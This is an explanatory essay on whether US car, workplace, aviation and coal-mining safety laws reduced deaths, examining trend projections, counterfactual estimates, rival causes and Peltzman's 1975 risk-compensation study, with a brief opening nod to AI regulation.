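# Did safety regulation reduce accidents? The evidence from cars, workplaces and aviation, and what it suggests for AI

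## The laws, the measures and the question

Safety regulation uses law to make products, workplaces and activities less dangerous. In the United States, federal safety rules date from 1926 for aviation, 1966 for cars and 1970 for workplaces. Deaths per flight, per mile driven and per worker have since fallen a long way. These rates were often falling before the main laws too, and economists, engineers and lawyers have argued since the 1970s over how much of the decline the laws caused. The argument now also matters to legislators who are weighing safety rules for artificial intelligence and looking to older industries for models. In *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026), for example, Bauranov urges regulators of driverless taxis to copy aviation.

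### Cars

Until the 1960s the states regulated American cars lightly, and often took their rules on brakes, headlamps and windscreen wipers from a professional body, the Society of Automotive Engineers (Canis 2020, *Motor Vehicle Safety*). Rising road deaths and Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on car design, changed the politics of car safety. Members of Congress complained that safety door latches became standard only ten years after engineers had shown them to be desirable and feasible (Encyclopedia.com, entry on the 1966 vehicle act). President Lyndon Johnson signed two safety acts on 9 September 1966.

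The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act* (1966) required the Secretary of Commerce to issue minimum vehicle performance standards that were practicable, met a safety need and gave objective criteria. The task soon passed to the new Department of Transportation, whose car safety agency has been called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 1970. The first standards were due by 31 January 1967 and had to be based on existing ones, so some of them described what careful manufacturers already did. Most took effect for cars built from January 1968. Haddon (1967) explained in *FMVSS Interpretation*, an official letter to belt makers, that Standard 208 would require a belt at every seating position in a passenger car from that date. Nield, an official of the same agency, wrote in another letter that an ordinary four-door saloon would need six lap belts, plus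 shoulder belts at the outer front seats if the frame above the windscreen lay where a head could strike it.

Manufacturers test their own models and fix a label to each vehicle certifying that it complies, and they need no government approval before sale. NHTSA then buys a sample from dealers, tests it, and can order a recall. The 1966 act also gave officials the right to enter factories, required manufacturers to notify buyers of safety defects by certified mail, and set fines of $1,000 per violation, up to $400,000 for a related series of violations.

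Two provisions have affected the research ever since. Congress barred the states from setting car standards that differed from the federal ones, so each standard took effect nationwide at once, and researchers had no state without it to use for comparison. The standards also apply only to new vehicles, so their benefits arrive slowly, as old cars leave the road. The average light vehicle was 11.8 years old in 2019, according to Canis.

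The companion law, the *Highway Safety Act* (1966), concerned drivers and roads. Congress required every state to run an approved programme covering driver education and licensing, vehicle inspection, accident records, road design, traffic control and emergency services. A state that refused could lose 10 per cent of its federal highway aid. Since the two laws began together, a national death rate alone cannot separate the effect of better cars from that of better state programmes. States began requiring people to wear seat belts in the mid-1980s.

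### Workplaces

States regulated factory safety before the federal government did. Massachusetts passed the first factory inspection law in 1877, requiring guards on machinery and protection at lifts and fire exits. *The OSH Act* (Hamilton, 2021) traces the history from that law through a century of mine explosions and factory fires. From the 1910s, the states added workers' compensation, insurance under which the employer pays an injured worker's medical bills and part of the lost wages regardless of fault, and the worker gives up the right to sue. All states had it by 1948.

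Congress passed the *Occupational Safety and Health Act* (1970) to assure safe and healthful working conditions "so far as possible" for everyone. The act created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which writes and enforces standards, and a separate research institute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* (2015), OSHA inspectors visit workplaces, issue citations for breaches and propose penalties, and employers can appeal to an independent commission and then to the federal courts. Where no specific standard applies, OSHA can rely on the General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of potentially harmful hazards. The act originally capped fines for wilful violations at $10,000 and allowed up to six months in prison for criminal cases, according to vLex's *Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970*.

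*OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University, describes OSHA as one of four "pillars" of American workplace safety. The others are the courts, compensation insurance and the labour market, where employers must pay more to fill dangerous jobs. The 1970 act that created OSHA also set up a national commission on compensation, which pressed the states to raise benefits. This made injuries more expensive for employers at about the time OSHA's inspectors started work.

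### Aviation

For two decades after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, pilots flew without licences in aircraft that nobody inspected. According to Bauranov, stunt flyers opposed federal control, while aircraft manufacturers asked for it because people would not buy tickets for something they associated with death. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and enforcing air traffic rules, as well as promoting the industry.

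That double role became awkward after a 1935 crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting and the investigation turned into a political fight. The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved oversight to a new authority outside the department and set up an Air Safety Board to investigate accidents. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. Congress then passed the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since 1967 the National Transportation Safety Board has investigated accidents separately from the agency that writes the rules. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have also been able to report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs.

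### The instruments

The three regimes combine the same few tools in different proportions.

- A safety standard is a legal requirement on how a product or workplace is built or equipped. Standard 208, which put belts in cars, is one.
- A use law is a legal requirement on the user, such as a state law that drivers fasten those belts.
- Inspections and fines are a way of enforcing standards on the spot. An OSHA inspector who finds an unguarded press can cite the employer and propose a penalty.
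- Licensing and certification make permission a condition of acting at all: nobody may fly passengers without a pilot's licence. The label on a car door is a weaker form, since the manufacturer certifies itself.
- Accident investigation produces findings about causes, which regulators and companies then act on. After investigators traced the 2009 loss of an Air France jet partly to iced-up speed sensors, Airbus replaced the sensors across two aircraft types.

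One rule can depend on another. A standard requiring cars to have seat belts does little for people who don't fasten them, and a law requiring people to wear seat belts does nothing in a car without them.

### Why a falling accident rate is not enough

A fatality rate is the number of deaths divided by a measure of exposure to the risk, such as miles driven, workers employed or flights made. A region with 30 road deaths in two billion miles of driving has a rate of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles.

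A law lowered the accident rate only if the rate is lower than it would have been without the law. Researchers can't observe that second rate, called the counterfactual, so they must estimate it. Suppose the rate is 5 when a law takes effect and 4 five years later. If the rate was already falling by 3 per cent a year and this pre-existing trend would have continued, the rate would have reached about 4.3 anyway, so the law accounts for less than a third of the drop. Projecting the trend forward is a guess, because the easy improvements may have run out or a new one may have been on the way. Manufacturing injury rates, by contrast, were rising in the late 1960s, and anyone who projects that rise into the 1970s will credit OSHA with a large effect.

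Many things besides law affect the road death rate. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, a study for NHTSA, lists the Interstate highways, campaigns against drunk driving, faster ambulances, better surgery, more women driving, and migration from the countryside to cities, where a mile of driving carries less risk. The baby-boom generation began to drive around 1965 and reached its safer late twenties around 1975, so demography alone was lowering the death rate during the first decade of the federal standards. Legislators also tend to act after a disaster or a run of bad years, and an unusually bad run tends to be followed by more ordinary years whatever they do.

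Manufacturers would have fitted some safety equipment without being required to, so NHTSA's analysts divide the gains from such equipment into voluntary benefits, from what makers fitted by choice, and attributable benefits, which the agency credits to its rules. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024) explain the method in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (the initials stand for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards). They start with the last model year in production on the 1 September before NHTSA published its proposal. If 30 per cent of cars met the standard that year, 50 per cent the next and 100 per cent after that, they count 30 points as voluntary in every year and the other 20, and later 70, as attributable.

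The split depends on the assumption that voluntary fitting would have stopped at 30 per cent. Mashaw and Harfst (2017), in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, doubt this for the recent period. They argue that NHTSA's rules since about 2000 have largely required equipment that carmakers were already installing or planning to install, and that might have become nearly universal without a rule. If so, the attributable column is too large. It could also be too small, because manufacturers may fit equipment early when they expect a rule, before any formal proposal. Simons and colleagues also note that some early equipment counted as voluntary may have fallen short of the final standard. Even with these faults, the split is better than none. An NHTSA press release, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, listed $17.3 trillion of benefits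 alongside the achievements of the agency's standards, although Simons and colleagues had classed $6.4 trillion of that sum as voluntary.

Researchers can estimate the counterfactual better with a natural experiment, a change that affects some groups but not others. If one state makes wearing seat belts compulsory in 1985 and its neighbour waits until 1987, the neighbour's death rate in between suggests what would have happened in the first state without the law. Federal law prevents such comparisons for most car equipment by barring states from setting differing standards, so the best natural experiments on road safety come from laws on using equipment, such as seat belt laws.

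Researchers making such comparisons have to guard against selection bias, which arises when the cases they study differ systematically from those they leave out. OSHA sends many inspectors to workplaces with bad records, so comparing those workplaces with uninspected ones will make inspections seem to cause injuries.

People may also respond to protection by taking more risk, as when a driver with better brakes follows the car ahead more closely. This is called risk compensation, offsetting behaviour or the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman. The offset share is the fraction of a measure's expected benefit that risk compensation cancels, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). If a device is expected to prevent 100 deaths but faster driving adds back 25, the offset share is 0.25. Its size in practice is disputed.

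### Four different effects

Much of the quarrel over whether "regulation works" comes from people answering different questions.

- What did having a regulator at all change? The comparison is with a country that has no OSHA but still has courts, compensation insurance and state factory laws.
- What did one rule change? Here the comparison is between, say, cars with and without a collapsible steering column.
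- What did one inspection change at the workplace the inspector visited?
- What would stricter enforcement change, meaning more inspections or larger fines than now?

The answer to one of these questions can be yes while the answer to another is no, as *OSHA's Role* shows. It finds that OSHA is not the main cause of the long decline in injuries, that most of the evidence shows accidents falling for two to five years at establishments OSHA has inspected, and that there is no evidence that more inspections or higher fines would improve safety much. All three can be true if inspectors reach few workplaces in any year. In an inspection study, a factory that fixes its machines for fear of a visit also counts as uninspected, so the comparison leaves out whatever the threat of inspection achieved, which is part of the effect of having a regulator at all.

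### The net-effect formula

For a single rule, the pieces fit together in one line of arithmetic:

proportional cut in harm = share of harm addressed × added uptake caused by the rule × effectiveness × (1 − offset share)

Suppose a device protects people in frontal crashes, and 1,000 people a year would die on a country's roads if no car had it.

| Factor | Invented value | Where evidence on it comes from |
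|---|---|---|
| Share of harm addressed | 0.40: frontal crashes cause 400 of the 1,000 deaths | Accident records and accident investigations |
| Added uptake | 0.60: 30 per cent of people would have had and used the device anyway, and 90 per cent do under the rule | Equipment records, the voluntary and attributable split, belt-use surveys before and after state laws |
| Effectiveness | 0.25: the device prevents a quarter of the deaths it could affect | Crash data comparing people with and without the equipment |
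| Offset share | 0.20: riskier driving cancels a fifth of the gain | Tests of whether protected people take more risk |

The product is 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.048, a cut of 4.8 per cent, or 48 lives a year. Ignoring voluntary uptake and risk compensation would give 0.40 × 0.90 × 0.25, or 90 lives. If uptake would have reached 70 per cent without the rule, the added uptake shrinks to 0.20 and the rule saves 16. Because the factors multiply, a rule can achieve little even when the device works very well, if one of the other factors is small.

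The formula assumes that people who comply because of the rule face average risk, but often they do not. For example, the most reckless drivers may be the last to buckle up. The formula also gives the effect for a single year. If a rule only speeds up a change that was already coming, as with the door latches, its benefit ends once the change would have happened anyway.

Long accident records, statistical models of the national death rate and comparisons between states are used to estimate the overall result directly, with every influence mixed in, rather than each factor separately. Randomised inspections do the same for the workplaces that inspectors visit, since injury counts there already reflect which hazards the inspector found, what the employer fixed and how the workers then behaved.

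## Accident rates before and after the laws

Deaths per mile on American roads have fallen by about 95 per cent in a century, and workplace deaths per worker have fallen almost as far. The year of the main federal law is hard to pick out on a chart of either rate, which some economists take as evidence that the laws did little.

### The road and workplace records

The longest official series on road deaths is the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), which gives annual figures up to 2024. Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles fell from 24.08 in 1921 to 14.00 in 1937, 7.24 in 1950 and 4.92 in 1961. The rate then rose in four of the next five years, to 5.50 in 1966, the year of the two safety acts. It fell to 3.25 by 1976 and 1.11 by 2010, when the long decline ended. It jumped to 1.38 in 2021, during the pandemic, and was back down to 1.19 in 2024.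 NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) estimates the 2025 rate at 1.10. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026) reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 in the same months of 2025.

The workplace record combines two sources whose figures do not match. The figures up to 1991 are estimates by the National Safety Council, a non-profit body, from a sample of establishments. In 1992 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began a census of fatal injuries to get an accurate count (Brown, 2020, *Nearly 50 years of occupational safety and health data*). Its staff confirm each death from documents such as death certificates and compensation records. The Council's rate was 37 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1933, 18 in 1970 and 9 in 1990. The census rate for 1995 was 4.9. The Bureau's *Figure 5. Workplace fatalities per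 100,000 workers, 1970–2013* puts both series in one column, so a reader who misses the source note will think that the death rate nearly halved in five years.

Most of that drop comes from the change of method. The CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* gives a third count, which government researchers compiled from death certificates. It puts the rate at 7.5 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1980, when the Council's estimate was 13, and at 4.3 in 1995, close to the census figure. Although the levels differ, the two rates fell at a similar pace, the Council's by 3.4 per cent a year from 1970 to 1990 and the death-certificate rate by 3.6 per cent a year from 1980 to 1995. Combining the Council's 1970 figure with the 1995 census figure gives a fall of 5 per cent a year, which overstates the decline.

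| Year | Road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Workplace deaths per 100,000 workers | Workplace source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 14.83 | 37 | National Safety Council |
| 1970 | 4.85 | 18.0 | National Safety Council |
| 1980 | 3.35 | 13.0 | National Safety Council |
| 1990 | 2.08 | 9.0 | National Safety Council |
| 2000 | 1.53 | 4.3 | Census |
| 2010 | 1.11 | 3.6 | Census |
| 2024 | 1.19 | 3.3 | Census, per full-time equivalent |

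The break in the workplace series has misled at least one defender of the law. In *Government regulations save lives on the job*, a short piece for the Economic Policy Institute, Eisenbrey compares an estimated 14,000 deaths in 1970 with an average of 6,359 a year in the 1980s and credits the 1970 act with an essential role in the improvement. The later figure is in line with the death-certificate count, which was 7,405 in 1980, but the Council's rate for that year implies about 12,800 deaths. By the Council's figures, deaths fell by less than a tenth during OSHA's first decade, though the workforce grew.

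The workplace death rate has also stopped falling. It has stayed between 3.3 and 3.7 since 2015, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026), and 5,070 people died in 2024. Non-fatal injuries and illnesses fell from 10.9 cases per 100 full-time workers in 1972 to 2.8 in 2018, by Brown's figures, but that survey began because of the 1970 act, so it has no figures from before the law. Airline deaths per flight have fallen further than either rate, though airliners crash so rarely that a single accident can greatly change a year's figure.

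### The argument from the missing break

In June 2022 the economist David Henderson posted a chart of workplace deaths from 1933 to 1993 on Econlib and asked readers to work out from the line alone when the government had started OSHA. He also asked why deaths were falling, and suggested they think about workers' real income. In *OSHA's Role in Promoting Occupational Safety and Health*, John Leeth calculates that the death rate was already falling by about 2.2 per cent a year before OSHA, against 3.5 per cent a year after it. Sam Peltzman reasoned similarly in his 1975 attack on the car standards, projecting the pre-1966 pattern of road deaths forward.

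The road figures give the argument a good deal of support. The death rate fell by an average of 3.2 per cent a year in the 45 years before 1966 and by 3.5 per cent a year in the 45 years after. The 41 per cent drop between 1966 and 1976, under the new standards, was about the same as the 40 per cent drop between 1937 and 1947, when there were none. *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* (Maheshri and Winston, 2026) describes the whole period from 1920 to 2010 as one decline averaging 3 per cent a year.

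A smooth trend in death rates can rule out some claims about a law's effect, because a law that halved deaths within a decade would produce an obvious break. *Health and Safety Regulation* records that Representative William Steiger, a sponsor of the 1970 act, predicted it would cut injuries by "50 percent or something like that". The workplace death rate fell by 28 per cent between 1970 and 1980, and some of that would have happened anyway.

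The workplace rate, however, did fall faster after 1970. Leeth's figure of 2.2 per cent a year comes from dividing the earlier fall by 33 years, but 1933 to 1970 is 37 years, which gives 1.9 per cent. At that pace, the rate would have reached 14.8 in 1980 and 12.2 in 1990. The Council's actual figures were 13 and 9, which are 12 and 26 per cent lower. These gaps are not estimates of OSHA's effect, since they also include the effects of anything else that changed after 1970. But Henderson's curve did get steeper in proportional terms after the law, which is nearly impossible to see on an ordinary chart because the numbers are getting smaller.

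### The answer changes with the starting year

Anyone who claims a break in the trend must compare it with an earlier trend and choose where that earlier trend starts. Each row below uses Federal Highway Administration data to find the average yearly change over a different period before the law, extends that change to 1976, and compares the result with the actual rate of 3.25.

| Stretch used for the trend | Average change per year | Predicted rate in 1976 | Actual rate compared with prediction |
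|---|---|---|---|
| 1946–1961 | −4.2% | 2.59 | 26% higher |
| 1921–1966 | −3.2% | 3.96 | 18% lower |
| 1956–1966 | −0.9% | 5.00 | 35% lower |
| 1961–1966 | +2.3% | 6.87 | 53% lower |

If the first row is right, roads were more dangerous in 1976 than they would have been without the laws, whereas if the last row is right, the laws halved the death rate. The arithmetic is sound in every row, but the first assumes that the rise of the early 1960s was temporary, and the last assumes that it was the new normal. The safe post-war trend had already broken down by 1966, which supports the case for the standards, but nobody knows how long the rise would have lasted without them.

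The result also depends on the end year. Extending the trend from 1921 to 1966 gives a predicted rate of 4.37 for 1973, only 4 per cent above the actual rate of 4.20. The gap widened in 1974, when the rate fell by 14 per cent. During the oil crisis that year, Americans drove less and Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles per hour to save fuel. A ten-year comparison therefore attributes to car design some of the reduction that came from slower driving.

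The same difficulty is sharper for manufacturing injuries. According to Leeth, lost-time injuries rose from about 12 per million hours worked in 1963 to 15.2 in 1970, or 3.4 per cent a year. Had that rise continued, the rate would have reached about 21 in 1980, and OSHA could have claimed to prevent 29 per cent of injuries merely by holding it at 15.2. But Robert Smith, an economist whose 1976 work Leeth cites, attributed the rise to an exceptionally tight labour market, in which factories ran near capacity, hired inexperienced people and worked long overtime. If he was right, injuries would have fallen back towards 12 after the boom without any law, and OSHA would deserve credit only for a fall of more than 21 per cent.

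Leeth adds a third possibility, that workers filing more claims may explain part of the rise in injuries that helped persuade Congress. Several states made workers' compensation more generous in those years, and workers file more claims when benefits replace more of their pay. The death rate did not rise in the late 1960s, and deaths are much harder to over-report than sprained backs.

### How large an effect the line can hide

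Suppose a death rate falls by 3 per cent a year with no new law. After ten years it has fallen by 26 per cent (0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74). Now suppose a law cuts the rate once by a further 9 per cent, about as much as the trend alone achieves in three years. If the whole effect came on one day, it would appear on a chart as a small step. But a car standard takes effect gradually, as old cars leave the road. Spread over the ten years, the extra cut turns a 26 per cent fall into a 33 per cent fall, and a yearly decline of 3.0 per cent into one of 3.9 per cent.

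Nobody could see a 9 per cent cut in road deaths by eye, because the yearly change in the death rate in the 1950s ranged from a rise of 0.5 per cent to a fall of 9.3 per cent. But a cut of that size would mean that the law prevented about 4,500 deaths in 1976, when 45,523 people died on the roads.

Nine per cent is also roughly the reduction one might hope for if OSHA's standards worked fairly well. Leeth reports that in 2010 two-fifths of workplace deaths were transport incidents, mostly on the highway, and another 18 per cent were assaults and other violent acts. Less than half came from the falls, moving equipment and toxic exposures that OSHA's standards generally address. If that share is 45 per cent and the standards prevent a fifth of those deaths, the overall rate falls by 9 per cent. The self-employed, whom OSHA doesn't cover, made up 7 per cent of the workforce but 22 per cent of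 the deaths, which would lower the figure.

So the missing break is good evidence against a very large effect and almost no evidence against a moderate one.

### Rival causes

Projecting a trend assumes that its causes stayed equally strong. That is easier to judge when the causes are known, but there are several candidates, and there are rarely reliable estimates of how much each contributed.

Henderson's explanation is rising income. As people grow richer, Leeth explains, they will give up more pay for a safer job, so the premium for dangerous work rises until some employers find it cheaper to remove the danger. The argument is reasonable, but Henderson did not estimate the effect. Growth in American real wages slowed sharply after 1973, yet the workplace death rate fell faster after 1970 than before. If income were the only cause, the decline should have slowed.

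Any before-and-after comparison of road deaths centred on 1966 will credit the car standards with some of the effect of the baby boomers' ageing, which weakens the case made by the law's defenders. The business cycle can also distort a comparison. Deaths per mile fell by 19 per cent between 1981 and 1983 and by 15 per cent between 2007 and 2009, both times around a deep recession. Both falls are larger than the hypothetical 9 per cent.

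Better roads lower the national rate even if cars and drivers stay the same. Suppose a mile on a motorway carries half the risk of a mile on an ordinary road. If a fifth of all driving moves to the motorway, the average risk falls by 10 per cent. The Interstate network grew during the years in dispute. Better medical care reduces deaths without preventing crashes. According to NHTSA, giving blood to badly bleeding patients before they reach hospital cuts their mortality by 37 per cent. The CDC researchers note that better trauma care lowers the workplace death rate too. Seat belts also lower it, because many workers die on the road.

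The shift from factory to office work gets too much credit for the fall in workplace deaths. Eisenbrey points out that in 2009 manufacturing had 2.5 deaths per 100,000 workers and the service sector 2.9. The dangerous jobs that disappeared were on farms and in mines. Leeth puts the 2010 rate at 27.9 in agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting and 0.9 in finance.

The CDC's mining figures allow a rough estimate of how much the shift away from mining reduced the national rate of workplace deaths. About a million people worked in American mines from 1911 to 1915, and around 3,300 of them died each year, compared with about 23,000 deaths across all industries in 1913. By the late 1990s mining employed 356,000 people, while the national workforce was more than three times as large as in 1913. If only mining's share of employment had changed, and every job had stayed as deadly as in 1913, the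 national rate would have fallen from 61 per 100,000 to about 54, or 12 per cent. It actually fell by over 90 per cent. In mining, yearly deaths dropped 37-fold. The smaller workforce accounts for a factor of 2.8, and safer mines for a factor of 13.

Workers' compensation may be the strongest rival to OSHA as an explanation for the faster fall in workplace deaths after 1970. Insurers charge employers with bad records more, at least for larger firms, so an accident costs the employer money even if no inspector visits. The economists Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated around 1990 that deaths at work would be something like a fifth to a third higher without workers' compensation, a difference equal to about ten to fifteen years of decline at the pre-1970 pace. The states raised benefits in the 1970s, partly because the national commission on compensation urged them to. According to *An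 Assessment of OSHA*, the commission found in 1972 that only 22 of the 50 states met even half of the Labor Department's suggested criteria. Some of the faster fall is therefore probably due to more expensive insurance. But state law makes compensation compulsory, so if it was the main cause, one kind of safety law did more than another.

### A trend has causes too

One reader of the Econlib post replied with a comparison to computing. The cost of a calculation has fallen along a nearly straight line for many decades, but nobody concludes that the transistor and the microchip didn't matter, because keeping a trend going takes new work. Another reader answered that in that case no single invention mattered much, and that going from no safety rules to some should show up in the trend.

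Existing state rules weaken this second reply. Before the federal laws, the states already had factory laws, compulsory compensation insurance and rules for cars. The trend before the federal laws includes whatever those rules achieved, so comparing accident rates before and after 1970 measures what OSHA added to state regulation. It is unclear how much the state laws achieved. Fishback, an economic historian, found that large coal companies worked to limit the scope of state mining laws and weaken their enforcement, and pressed for rules that put more of the burden on miners than on managers. In manufacturing, states whose factories were larger on average adopted safety laws earlier.

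Public money also paid for some of the progress that appears on a chart as the background trend. After an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed a reported 362 men and boys in 1907, Congress founded the Bureau of Mines in 1910 to improve safety. The CDC researchers credit safer explosives, better ventilation and rock dust, which stops coal dust from igniting, with large early reductions in explosion deaths. Those deaths fell from an average of 477 a year in 1906–1910 to fewer than 3 a year in the early 1990s.

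The road death rate has not kept to its old trend since 2010. If it had continued to fall by 3 per cent a year, it would have been 0.72 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. The actual rate was nearly two-thirds higher, even though Congress had not repealed the car standards. The decline had also stalled for the five years before 1966, so it might not have resumed on its own.

A third Econlib reader raised a deeper problem. The public demand for safety that gets laws through Congress also pushes employers and carmakers to act without being required to. *An Assessment of OSHA* notes that in a brief period around 1970, Congress passed laws on coal mines, air pollution, consumer products and car safety as well as workplaces. Even a clear break in the accident trend in 1970 would not show which of these laws, or which change in public attitudes, had caused it.

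### Three laws in one industry

National totals can separate causes only where something varies, such as when a policy arrives in some places or periods and not in others. Maheshri and Winston, who severely criticize most research on car safety, accept that totals can give credible answers in such cases. Coal mining offers some of that variation because Congress regulated it three times within thirty years, with different degrees of force. The 1941 act let federal inspectors into mines but gave them no power to order changes. The 1952 act gave them limited powers and left the smallest mines largely alone. The 1969 act, which followed an explosion that killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia, required four federal inspections a year at every underground mine and let inspectors close a mine if they found a life-threatening hazard, as ISHN's *Historic coal mine safety law turns 45* (2015)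 describes.

Lewis-Beck and Alford (1980), in *Can Government Regulate Safety?*, applied a method called interrupted time-series analysis to the industry's death rate. In its usual form it fits one equation to the whole series:

rate = a + b × year + c × (1 after the law, 0 before) + d × (years since the law)

Here b is the pre-existing trend, c is any sudden drop when the law takes effect, and d is any change in the slope afterwards. With several laws, each gets its own c and d, and the researchers test whether these are larger than ordinary year-to-year variation could produce. Lewis-Beck and Alford found that the 1941 and 1969 acts significantly reduced the death rate, but the 1952 act did not.

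This pattern is better evidence than a single before-and-after comparison. Incomes rose, hospitals improved and mining became more mechanised throughout the period, but there is no obvious reason for any of these trends to have sped up in 1941 and 1969 but not in 1952. The last change is also hard to explain by a steady trend because it was so large. By the CDC's figures, the coal death rate fell by about 50 per cent between 1966–1970 and 1971–1975, whereas a steady decline of 3 per cent a year would have cut it by 14 per cent in five years.

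Some of the drop may still have come from the timing of the law. Congress passed the 1969 act because of the Farmington disaster, which also raised the average for the earlier period. Mine operators become more careful after a catastrophe, and Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues found that accident rates fall in a state after a mine disaster there. This added caution would have begun at about the same time as the law.

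Four years before Lewis-Beck and Alford, the same David Henderson who later posted the OSHA chart had reached a different conclusion in a doctoral dissertation, *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining* (Henderson 1976), though the two studies agree on the 1952 act. Henderson found no effect of the 1952 act on injuries, some benefit from a 1966 amendment, which also drove many small mines out of business, and no effect of the 1969 act on deaths. To test the 1969 act, Henderson predicted death rates for 1970 to 1973 from earlier years and checked whether the actual rates fell outside the margin of error. Because one explosion can kill dozens of miners, a test based on only four yearly figures could easily miss a real improvement. The result is better evidence that the 1969 act had no immediate effect than that it had none at all.

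The effect of later mining law is also disputed. The CDC researchers report that deaths in metal and other non-coal mines fell by 33 per cent after a 1977 act, comparing 1976–1980 with 1981–1985. In the Cato Institute's *Saving Lives or Wasting Resources*, a lawyer who advises mining companies argues that no reliable evidence shows the act made mines safer. The long-term trend and a deep recession in the second period might together have produced a fall of close to a third, so the figure does little to settle the dispute.

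Lewis-Beck and Alford also named five conditions that distinguished the laws that worked: a law's place in the order of legislation, its provisions, its enforcement, the population it covers and its goals. They judged that the first two favoured OSHA and the other three did not. Inspection rates illustrate their doubt about enforcement. The 1969 act requires inspectors to visit every underground coal mine four times a year. In 2011, by Leeth's count, federal and state inspectors made 92,704 visits to some eight million workplaces, or one visit per workplace every 86 years, so a coal mine could expect an inspector about 350 times as often as an ordinary workplace.

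## Statistical models of the 1960s car standards

Extending a single trend beyond 1966 gives an answer that depends on the year in which the trend starts. Sam Peltzman tried to avoid this problem in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1975, by projecting the causes of the death rate along with the trend. He concluded that, on balance, the federal car standards had saved no lives, the best-known claim in the dispute. *Business Week* covered the work heavily that June, according to Reason's *Spotlight* profile (1976). Over the next ten years, other researchers repeated the analysis with different variables, data and assumptions, and most of them got a different answer.

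### How the equation worked

Peltzman started from engineering studies, which estimated how much each device protects people in a crash and scaled that up to the whole country. By their estimates, yearly road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the required equipment. About 55,000 people a year were dying on American roads in the early 1970s, so the estimates amount to roughly 11,000 lives saved a year.

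Peltzman thought this was too high for two reasons. Buyers would have wanted some of the equipment even without a law, and drivers might respond to safer cars by driving less carefully. In the net-effect formula, the first reason lowers the added uptake and the second raises the offset share. Popular accounts of the paper usually mention only the less careful driving.

To find out how much of the 20 per cent was left, Peltzman fitted an equation to the years before the standards, 1947 to 1965. In outline it was:

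log(death rate) = a + b × log(cost of an accident) + c × log(income) + d × log(speed) + e × log(alcohol consumption) + f × log(proportion of young people) + g × year

The first two causes come from economic theory. According to the summary by Robertson (1977) in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, drivers hurry to have more time for earning, and hold back because a crash would be expensive. Since the variables are in logarithms, each coefficient is a percentage response, so if c were 0.5, a 1 per cent rise in income would go with a 0.5 per cent rise in the death rate. The year term covers steady changes that have no variable of their own, such as improvements in roads and hospitals.

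Peltzman then put the actual values of income, speed and the other variables for 1966 to 1972 into the equation and calculated the death rate they implied. The gap between this counterfactual and the actual rate was his estimate of the standards' effect. The gap would include any change in driving that the standards caused, because the equation reflected only how people drove before 1966. In a 2016 Chicago Booth Review interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalled giving this calculation to a research assistant, who could not find any benefit.

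The projection extends a trend from before 1966, so it includes any effect of earlier state rules. Robertson points out that state laws were the first to require seat belts in cars.

### What Peltzman found

The actual death rate was about what the equation predicted. Peltzman wrote that the result he could put forward "most confidently" was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) opens by quoting that sentence. He called the offsets to the engineers' 20 per cent estimate "virtually complete".

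Peltzman also ran the calculation separately for car occupants and for everyone else. Fewer occupants died than the equation predicted, but more pedestrians did, and there were more non-fatal accidents. Peltzman took this as a sign that people in safer cars were driving with more "intensity", his term for speed, thrills and anything else a driver can gain by giving up some safety.

The split between occupant and pedestrian deaths matters more than the total, because a net effect of zero has two possible explanations. If carmakers would have fitted the same equipment anyway, the law changed neither occupant nor pedestrian deaths. If drivers cancelled the benefit by driving more aggressively, crashes should rise, and so should deaths among pedestrians, who gain nothing from a padded dashboard. Only the extra pedestrian deaths point to the second explanation, so the 1975 paper's case for risk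 compensation depends on them.

Peltzman's abstract, reproduced in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, reports a shift from occupant to pedestrian deaths in the national yearly figures "but not cross-section", meaning not in his comparison of states. The catalogue of SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute, carries a version of the abstract that leaves those words out, so a reader who knows only that version will think the evidence stronger than Peltzman said it was.

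Comparing states was a weak test. Every state had the same federal standards from the same date, so states' exposure to them differed only through things like how many of their cars were new. States with newer cars also tend to be richer, with better roads and hospitals, and it is hard to separate those advantages from the effect of the standards.

Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists made up about a quarter of American road deaths in the mid-1970s, or about a third as many as vehicle occupants. If the standards cut occupant deaths by 10 per cent, deaths in the other group had to rise by about 30 per cent to cancel the gain. A rise that large within a few years should be easy to find and to explain.

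Peltzman was more cautious in a longer version published at the end of the same year. According to the summary of Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, the evidence was "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking", which is a much weaker claim than complete offset.

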